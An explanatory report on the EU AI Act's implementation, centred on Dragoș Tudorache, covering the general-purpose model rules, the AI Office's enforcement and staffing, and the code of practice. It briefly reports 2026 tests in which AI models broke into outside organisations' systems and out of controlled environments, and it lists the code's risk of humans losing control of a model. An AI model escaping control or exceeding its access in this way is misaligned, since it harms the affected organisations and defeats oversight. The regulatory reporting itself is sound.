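# Dragoș Tudorache on implementing the EU AI Act: the AI Office, codes of practice and standards

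## Tudorache's role and the rules for general-purpose AI

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit. It also places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, reached a deal on it in December 2023 and held their formal votes on 13 March and 21 May 2024, according to European Sources Online. The Act entered into force that August and applies in stages, which left much of the practical work for after the vote. The Commission had to staff a regulator, and somebody had to write the code of practice and the technical standards explaining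 how companies can comply.

Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, were Parliament's co-rapporteurs for the Act, the members who lead the work on a bill and negotiate it with governments. Tudorache left Parliament in 2024 and now advises a member of the Commission. Benifei was still in Parliament in October 2026, when Jahangir interviewed him for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) about liability for harm done by AI.

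### From co-rapporteur to Commission adviser

Tudorache was a judge and a civil servant before he worked on AI. He told Romanian teenagers in an online discussion in May 2026 that he became a judge in the town of Galați at 22 and quit three years later, surprising his colleagues (published by Burcă as *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism*). He went to Kosovo just after the NATO bombing of 1999 and helped set up its institutions, first for the OSCE, Europe's regional security organisation, and then for the United Nations. From 2005 to 2007 he worked in the Commission's office in Romania as the country prepared to join the EU. According to a speaker profile from the European Internet Forum, over the next decade he handled migration files at the Commission and led a coordination and strategy unit during the 2015 refugee crisis. He then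 joined Dacian Cioloș's government in Bucharest, where he ran the prime minister's office and served as minister for communications and as interior minister.

Tudorache became interested in AI in 2015, when he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines smarter than people, according to a magazine profile summarised in Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU's regulation of AI*. He entered the European Parliament in 2019 hoping to work on AI rules. He chaired its special committee on artificial intelligence in the digital age, and an OECD biography lists him as rapporteur on the Act for the civil liberties committee.

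He gave the teenagers a more down-to-earth account of the law's origins, saying that the public first worried about recruitment software that had learned old prejudices from its training data and amplified them. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since he has said elsewhere that both everyday and existential risks drew his interest, and the Act has rules aimed at each.

By spring 2024 the law was nearly finished and the Commission was setting up the AI Office, the department that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The office had no head, and Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* noted speculation that Tudorache, who was not standing for re-election and had confirmed no plans, might take the post. Kroet (2024), in *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer*, named two possible candidates, Tudorache and Lucilla Sioli, a Commission director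 who later got the job.

On 13 June 2024 Table.Media (2024) relayed a story from the French outlet Contexte that Tudorache would head the Office's new AI Safety unit, which oversees the testing of general-purpose models, particularly the riskiest ones. The appointment was plausible because, according to Table.Media, he had pushed hard for a European AI agency or office during the negotiations.

The appointment did not happen. Four days later, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) listed the safety post as vacant, with an announcement unlikely before the summer. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it was still unfilled in the autumn of 2025. In December 2025 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades in digital policy. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI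 safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, wrote that the post had been empty since the Office began, so Tudorache never held it. There is no public explanation of why he was not appointed after the Contexte story.

Tudorache instead joined the cabinet (a commissioner's private office of political advisers) of Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president for industrial strategy, in 2024. The Commission's staff page gives his title as "Diplomatic Advisor, Economic Security and Tech Sovereignty". Most of his job is foreign and trade policy, including relations with the United States and China, free trade negotiations and the screening of foreign investment. Under responsibilities outside the portfolio, the page lists following cloud and AI, chips and several other sectors for Séjourné, along with the work of Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president in charge of digital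 policy. The list does not include the AI Act itself.

Tudorache's statements need to be read differently depending on when he made them. Up to mid-2024 he spoke as a legislator, with a stake in defending a bill he had negotiated but free to say what he expected of the Commission. Since the move he has been a Commission adviser, who can hardly criticise the Commission's enforcement in public, so we can infer very little about his opinion of a subject from his silence on it. There are also few statements from this second period. In the May 2026 discussion he defended, in general terms, having a law at all. He told the teenagers that the EU had once asked social media platforms to sign a voluntary code against terrorist propaganda, and that all of them had signed but were still not doing enough ten years later. He did not mention the AI Office, the code of practice for general-purpose models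 or the high-risk rules' postponement, which became law that July.

### Two tiers of duties

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The law distinguishes the model from the finished application, which it calls a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and the language model underneath it is the general-purpose model. A company that keeps its model inside its own product must still follow the model rules because, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, releasing the system also counts under the Act as putting the model on the market.

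Article 53, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, sets duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation that covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations under the Act. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

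Open-source models are partly exempt. The two documentation duties do not apply if the licence is free and the provider publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and information on its architecture and use. The copyright policy and the public summary are still required.

The exemption disappears for models in the upper tier, those with "systemic risk". The Act means by this a risk specific to the most capable models, with a significant effect on the EU market because of their reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and able to spread at scale through the products built on them. Article 55 adds four duties for their providers:

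- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures;
- to protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

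Neither article specifies how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable. In both tiers, a provider can rely on the voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows neither has to convince the Commission that its own method is adequate.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a model can enter the upper tier. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", judged with appropriate technical tools and benchmarks. The law presumes a model has these capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). A thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. The second way is for the Commission to designate the model as having equivalent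 capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

Training compute is a crude proxy for danger. Its great advantage is that the company knows the figure early, whereas a capability test requires a model to test. Mishcon's *Recital 112* page, which reproduces the relevant part of the Act's preamble, explains that training takes a lot of planning and providers allocate computing power up front, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. They must notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing it or learning that they will.

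The compute threshold is a crude measure, and the Act allows for errors in both directions. Under Article 52, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The presumption is therefore rebuttable, but the provider bears the burden of proof and the Commission decides. A model trained with less compute can still enter the upper tier by designation. Designation probably matters more over time, because better training methods let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make that necessary. At the end of July 2026, the threshold in force was still 10^25 operations.

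### Why models got rules of their own

Most of the Act classifies AI by use. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk because of its purpose, regardless of the technology behind it. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, and Tudorache explained why most fully in an interview on the One Decision podcast episode *Iran, Surprise UK Elections, AI*, released on 23 May 2024, two days after the Council's vote.

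The hosts were the journalist Julia Macfarlane and Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service. Macfarlane put a hostile version of the story to Tudorache. She said that OpenAI had lobbied to keep its models out of the high-risk category, that the Act had kept them out, and that Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights had concluded that the companies "got what they asked for".

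Tudorache flatly rejected this. He said the Act assigns applications to risk categories by their purpose, and foundation models (an older name for general-purpose models) "don't have a defined purpose". The same model can draft a poem or screen a loan application, so nobody can say whether it is high-risk until someone decides what to use it for. The legislators therefore had to "craft a different regime".

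That argument alone would justify leaving models out of the law and regulating only the applications, which is roughly what the companies wanted. But Tudorache's second argument is that the developer of a very powerful model has a responsibility separate from that of whoever applies it, because a fault in the model will "cascade" into the many products that other companies build on it. A bank that builds a loan tool on someone else's model can test the tool, but it cannot inspect how the model learned or fix the model itself. The European Commission makes the same point in its published questions and answers on general-purpose models, where it says that companies further down the chain need a good understanding of the model before they can integrate it and fulfil their own obligations.

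Macfarlane asked how the scheme applied to OpenAI's Voice Engine, which could imitate a speaker from a fifteen-second recording and which the company was holding back in an election year, and suggested that it belonged among the banned manipulative systems. Tudorache replied that Voice Engine was a model, so it would fall into one of the two tiers depending on how powerful it was. In either tier, OpenAI would have to show the regulator how it had trained the model. Products that generate artificial voices would also have to label their output, and anyone who used the model to influence an election would come under the high-risk rules for that use. He declined to go further, saying "I'm not the regulator". Three weeks later, he was reported to be about to run the unit that tests such models.

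Tudorache's answer to Chander was right on the narrow point that OpenAI did not escape regulation, and he expected it to land in the top tier on the figures of the day. But he did not mention how much less the Act specifies for models than for high-risk systems, whose requirements it spells out at length. The upper-tier duties for models take up four short points and leave the substance to a code that nobody had yet written. He also slightly overstated the transparency rules. He said OpenAI would have to be open about the copyrighted material in its training data, but Article 53 asks for a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, which is well short of a list of works. In May 2024, whether the separate regime for models would be strict or lenient still depended on later choices. Tudorache more or less conceded this when Dearlove asked if the law was workable, saying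 that "the proof of the pudding is in the eating" and that successful implementation was not guaranteed.

Tudorache also conceded that the Act was "not yet equipped" to deal with artificial general intelligence, which he described as something like consciousness in an algorithm. If AI reached that point, he said, governments, including China's, would have to decide together what to allow.

### When the model rules begin

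Tudorache told One Decision that the law would start to apply to large language models in a year. It took slightly longer, and the rules took effect in stages. Under Article 113 of the Act, the chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The article that lets the Commission fine providers of these models did not apply until the Act's general start date a year later, and neither did the Commission's powers to investigate them, which are in a different chapter. For that year, providers had binding duties but the Commission could not punish a breach. The enforcement powers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that day. They include the power to demand access to the models themselves, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

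| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The AI Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, did not change these dates. It did postpone the rules for listed high-risk systems to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The last row of the table comes from Article 111, which creates an odd cutoff. A model released on 1 August 2025 has two years to comply, while one released two days later had to comply at once.

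## The AI Office: its powers, its staff and its first cases

Under the Commission's original proposal, national authorities in the 27 member states would have enforced the AI Act. Tudorache thought this was a mistake and wanted a single European body. He gave his reasons at CSIS, a Washington think tank, in the second half of 2022, while Parliament was still working on its version of the bill. The transcript is titled *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*.

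One reason was consistency, since Tudorache expected 27 regulators to interpret the same rules differently, as he said had happened with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The host, Gregory Allen, gave the example of a company that is cleared by a German regulator and then learns it is liable in France, and Tudorache agreed. He argued that a central enforcer would help business, since a company cannot make much use of a single market if the rules differ in practice from country to country.

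The other reason was expertise. Tudorache said that governments struggle to attract and keep people who understand AI. He did not think it would work for 27 countries each to compete for them, and he thought only a central body could hope to compete with private employers. The argument is sound but incomplete. A central office stops governments from outbidding one another for the same specialists, but it still has to compete with AI companies for them while offering public-sector pay.

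In his amendments, Tudorache proposed a "European AI Center" with a board of member states. AI developers and representatives of users would take part in decisions. He wanted the same arrangement for the EU's other digital laws. The AI Office is more modest because the Commission takes the decisions.

Tudorache's remark about talent is the closest he came to warning about the Office's capacity, and he made it before the Office existed. He did not mention budgets at CSIS or in the One Decision interview of May 2024, and he is not known to have warned publicly about the Office's staffing or money since it opened. In that interview he conceded that success was not guaranteed, but said the law contained the tools for it. He said the negotiators had been "haunted" by earlier EU laws, including the GDPR, and had tried to write a text that authorities would find easier to apply.

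He returned to the subject in September 2024 in the CSIS podcast episode *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache*. About seventeen minutes are on the future of the AI Office, according to the running order. The episode page has no transcript and no summary of his views.

### From notification to fine

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion trains a model past the Act's compute threshold. It has two weeks to notify the AI Office, and it must meet the upper-tier duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the Office can then use, in order of increasing severity.

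The Office would normally start by requesting information under Article 91. It can demand the technical documentation, the summary of the training data, reports on the model and other evidence of compliance. A company that does not answer, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, can be fined for that alone. The Office can send a request without suspecting a breach or opening a formal investigation.

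If the Office cannot settle the matter from the documents, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so after the Act's scientific panel issues a "qualified alert" about systemic risk, and it can appoint members of the panel to do the testing. The company must give access to the model through an API (an interface that lets outside software query the model) or by other means, including access to the source code. Before demanding access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

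If the evaluation finds that the company has not dealt with a serious risk, Article 93 lets the Office require it to comply with its duties or reduce the risk. In the most extreme case, the Office can restrict the model's availability, or have it withdrawn from the market or recalled. These measures work best on a model that runs on the company's own servers, because nobody can recall published weights that people have already downloaded.

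The company can also try to settle by using another structured dialogue to offer commitments that address the risk. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it sees no grounds for further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often change their behaviour to end a case without a finding that they broke the law. Settling could save years of litigation, but only if the commitments are specific enough for the Office to check. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues end in vague assurances, other companies will conclude that the Office is reluctant to fight.

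The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For our company, with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. Our company could face fines of up to €800 million (4%) under the GDPR and €1.2 billion (6%) under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Act's fines for model providers are therefore comparatively low, although losing access to the EU market could cost a company far more than €600 million.

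### Products built on a provider's own model

Tudorache got the central enforcer he wanted for models, but only partly for the products built on them. Before the AI Omnibus, the AI Office had a role in supervising applications whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The Omnibus widened that role in some respects and narrowed it in others.

The main extension is to corporate groups. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Office should have exclusive responsibility even when one company in a group develops the model and another develops the application. That responsibility also covers companies in the group that use the application. The Commission gains similar powers over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, which it already supervises under the Digital Services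 Act. Reports of serious incidents also go to the AI Office under the amendments, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* gives a substantial list of exceptions: AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, certain high-risk systems, and AI used in law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the courts. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes this as a limit on the Office's powers, which is fair for those sectors. But for an ordinary consumer chatbot, the Office's position is stronger than before.

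Supervision of an AI system therefore depends on who built the system and who built its underlying model. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the application and the model. If a small software company builds its own chatbot on the same OpenAI model, a national authority supervises the chatbot, while the Office remains responsible for the model. A third enforcer, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees AI systems that EU institutions use.

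Some of the fragmentation that worried Tudorache in 2022 therefore remains. So far, delay has caused more trouble than conflicting interpretations. The Omnibus's preamble lists the late creation of national governance structures as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected. When enforcement began, the European Commission wrote in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement would depend on member states designating their authorities and giving them enough resources.

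The Omnibus does take up another of Tudorache's ideas. At CSIS he argued for "sandboxes" at every level from the city to the whole EU. In a sandbox, a company can try out a product with the regulator's help before selling it. The AI Office can now set up an EU-level sandbox for the applications it supervises, with priority access for smaller companies.

Governments were less sure how readily the Office should open cases. During the Omnibus negotiations, one draft required it to start proceedings whenever it reasonably suspected a breach. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* reported that the next draft only allowed it to. A regulator with few staff needs some freedom to choose its cases, but that freedom also makes it easier to avoid difficult ones.

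### How many people work there

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they measure different things. The larger figure covers the whole Office, which does other work besides supervising models.

In the autumn of 2025 Transformer reported that the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. The Office had hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Its safety unit had attracted some well-qualified people, including the Oxford researcher Jan Brauner and recruits from Google and Britain's AI Security Institute. But the unit still had no head, and the post of lead scientific adviser was also vacant.

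The next official staffing figure came in 2026. News of Anthropic's Mythos model had led the Polish MEP Piotr Müller to ask whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced AI. Digital commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

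The Office would have had about 160 people by the start of 2026 if it had filled all 35 posts and lost nobody. Months later it was apparently still some way short, although "more than 140" is imprecise. By August 2026 it had filled both senior posts, with Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The 60-member scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting when the enforcement powers began.

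The lowest figure comes from Stan, who reported in late July 2026 that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. This may be the safety unit that Virkkunen put at over 40, after a few departures or with a narrower definition of staff, or it may be a smaller group within that unit. Neither Stan nor the Commission has explained the difference, but it is too small to matter much.

The July recruitment matters more. Three days after Stan's article, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 are additional to the existing unit, between 74 and about 80 people now supervise the models. But McNeil also called them a "new team", and 38 is close to 36, so some people may have been counted twice, and the total could still be around 40.

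Either figure is low for the task. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has somewhere between a quarter and half of that. It sent its first round of questions to more than 30 companies, so it has between one and three people per company, and some of those companies release several models a year. It must also supervise the applications that the Omnibus assigned to it.

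Legislators evidently saw the problem. In the Omnibus's preamble, they call on the Commission to give the Office adequate people, money and technical resources, including enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. But the request is "without prejudice" to the EU's budget procedures, so it guarantees no new money.

### The first four months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up August 2026*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions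 dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Christoph had suggested something similar in May. A broad round of questions would make information requests a routine part of supervision, whereas waiting for something to go wrong would suggest that the regulator was reactive. The Office did not get to choose between the two. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported in September that AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had got into the systems of outside organisations during tests.

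In October the Office requested information from two of these companies on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, Virkkunen said in Dublin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, the Office had found the documents they voluntarily disclosed insufficient. Before it gained its new powers in August, the Office could ask for more information but could not compel companies to provide it.

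By early December the Commission had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced any fine or any restriction on a model under these powers.

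Critics have found this response inadequate. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that existing safeguards against AI threats were "entirely inadequate". His complaint went beyond the AI Office, since he was also talking about staff at AI companies who feel powerless to slow things down. Christoph says more specifically that the Office has too few people for its mandate, and that outside experts able to evaluate the most advanced models are even scarcer.

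The Commission responds on resources mainly by citing Virkkunen's staff count and the July expansion. On pace, it says that enforcement has begun and that it is ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. Regnier told reporters that the Commission took the incidents very seriously and was in close contact with the companies, but he gave no details of those talks.

The evidence so far does little to support the charge that the AI Office is slow. The Digital Services Act is the best comparison, since the Commission enforces it too. Its main duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, within months. None of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by January, it will have kept to roughly the same schedule with a smaller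 and less experienced team. That schedule may still be too slow for AI, because a company may have replaced the model under investigation several times before the case ends.

The complaint about resources is much stronger. Sending questionnaires to 30 companies takes relatively little work, but reading the answers, spotting what is missing and testing a model independently require the kind of specialists Tudorache expected governments to struggle to hire.

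Staffing will not help if the Act does not cover these incidents. Legal experts questioned in October whether it does, because the incidents took place during tests and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's text gives this argument some support, because the upper-tier duties also cover risks from a model's development. Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on the EU market at the time.

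The dates could also be a problem, because both companies disclosed their incidents in July 2026, just before the Commission gained the power to fine them. They may argue that it cannot punish them for what happened earlier. A refusal to answer the October requests would be a simpler case, since the Commission had its powers by then.

Tudorache has made no known public comment on these cases, and his earlier statements could help either side. At CSIS in 2022 he said that someone who had only written code was "regulation free" if the code was not on the market and had no effects. By May 2024 he was arguing that developers of powerful models had responsibilities of their own. He also told One Decision that governments might one day have to confine the most dangerous AI to a "controlled environment". The models in the 2026 incidents had already got out of environments that their developers meant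 to control, though they were far from the conscious machine that he thought the Act was not yet equipped to handle.

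## The code of practice for general-purpose models

Tudorache had lost faith in voluntary codes before he finished negotiating the AI Act. In September 2023 he told Axios (*An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington*) that the EU had once expected a code of conduct on misinformation to be enough to deal with social media, but had realised six or seven years later that voluntary compliance alone achieves nothing. The White House was then relying on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Tudorache called them a good start but a temporary fix, because they depended on the companies' self-discipline and "their own moral compass".

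Tudorache was still making the argument in May 2026, this time citing the platforms' code on terrorist propaganda. According to Burcă, he contrasted the EU's approach with the American approach of trusting companies to behave responsibly. He gave the example of a bank that uses an algorithm to set interest rates. A customer wants a minimum guarantee that skewed training data will not make their loan more expensive than a neighbour's, and he thought only a law could provide that.

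During the negotiations in November 2023, Germany, France and Italry rejected binding rules for foundation models and wanted developers to regulate themselves (Fortune, 2023). They lost, and the Act imposes legal duties on developers. But it leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which at first glance resembles the kind of document Tudorache had warned about.

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

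A company that refuses to sign the code still has the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, and the Commission can fine it for breaching them. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that Article 56 only requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes that help companies apply those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that this code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

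Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, said in CSIS's *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025) that the code works "like a checklist" for her staff. A company that has not signed must show that it complies in another way, and the Office will have to ask it more questions. She added that there was nothing "particularly unfriendly" about this.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so companies that sign it can still be found in breach of the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the AI Office promised that during the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not implemented everything immediately. That concession ended on 2 August 2026. Signatories still benefit from less paperwork and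 a clearer idea of what the regulator will check.

Tudorache objected to relying "solely" on voluntary compliance, so the code is compatible with his position. But because Article 55 leaves the substance to the code, the people who wrote it strongly influenced what the law means in practice. The AI Office is supposed to review the code at least every two years, and harmonised standards may eventually replace it.

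### How the experts wrote it

The Commission first planned to start the process with model developers alone. In July 2024 a group of MEPs, including Benifei, objected that this could let companies "define concrete practices on their own terms", according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). The MEPs wanted academics, civil society and other businesses involved. The AI Office then opened up the process after considerable public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

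The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former MEP. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September 2024. The Commission later counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

The experts produced a first draft in November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025. The final text was due in early May but did not appear until 10 July, a little over three weeks before the duties began to apply.

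Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, said that the companies still had better access than anyone else (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). They found that model developers, including 15 American companies, had dedicated workshops with the working group chairs. Others at workshops could mostly only upvote questions and comments with emojis on an online platform. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels.

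Separate workshops for developers are hard to reconcile with Regnier's answer. There was a reasonable case for holding them, since the experts needed to know how companies test their models, but such access also helps companies argue for weaker rules. The changes between drafts are better evidence of whether they got weaker rules than the workshop attendance lists are.

### What signatories have to do

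The code has three chapters. The first two, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and the third, on safety and security, applies only to those in the upper tier.

Under the transparency chapter, a company fills in a standard form for each model it distributes in the EU. The form covers topics including licensing, technical specifications, intended uses and training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Act's open-source exemption also applies to this chapter.

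Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) summarise the copyright chapter's five measures for the European Parliament in *The European Union's AI code of practice*. A signatory adopts a copyright policy, collects only material it can lawfully access, and respects machine-readable opt-outs when it crawls the web. It also takes steps to stop its model from producing infringing output and gives rights holders a contact point for complaints.

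The safety and security chapter is much longer. Its drafters said in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones.

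A company first writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risks across all its models. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. It then assesses the model.

It first has to identify the risks. Four are compulsory for every model in the upper tier:

- helping someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack;
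- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model;
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulating large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, one scenario might be a criminal gang using it to attack hospitals.

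In the analysis, the company estimates how likely and how serious that harm would be. It gathers outside evidence, such as past incidents and expert opinion, and tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. Some tests must be open-ended, to reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The estimate can be either a range of probabilities and costs in euros or a label such as "moderate". That flexibility is sensible when the science is immature, but it makes companies' estimates hard to compare.

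The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. In our example, a lower tier might cover models that help a beginner write malware, and a higher one models that can break into a well-defended network by themselves. The company has to explain why a model in a given tier is safe enough to release, with a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that underestimate the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not develop, release or use the model further until it has reduced the risk.

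This step gives companies the most discretion. Julia Macfarlane had suggested to Tudorache on One Decision that powerful firms were "marking their own homework", and here the company does set the criteria for judging its own model. The code limits this discretion. A company that uses no independent evaluator before release has to justify that choice, and after release it must normally give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The AI Office can read the company's reasoning and disagree with it, but neither the code nor the Act sets a maximum level of risk.

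If the model fails, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It can filter the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, monitor what users ask, or limit access to people it has vetted. These safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The company must also protect the model from theft by insiders and by outside attackers, whom the code describes as the equivalent of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. These security measures do not apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

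The company normally sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. The report includes the justification for release, the test results and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version. Companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

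Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved. Reasonable suspicion that the model directly or indirectly caused the harm is enough to trigger them.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
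| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The five-day deadline would probably apply to the 2026 tests in which models got into other organisations' systems, if those incidents count as serious and the Act covers the models involved.

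### Who has signed

In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

The European Commission's list had 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September, eight names were gone and one had been added. The Commission's page does not explain the changes, but none of the eight was a major model developer.

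Meta is the most prominent American company to refuse to sign the code. It complained that the code would hold back innovation and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and they were not on the September list either.

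The code therefore covers most of the leading Western developers but few of the companies that publish the most capable open-weight models. The AI Office has to supervise those companies in the harder way that Sioli described. In August 2026, it sent its first round of questions to more companies than had signed the code, so some of the recipients were not signatories.

### The letter of March 2025

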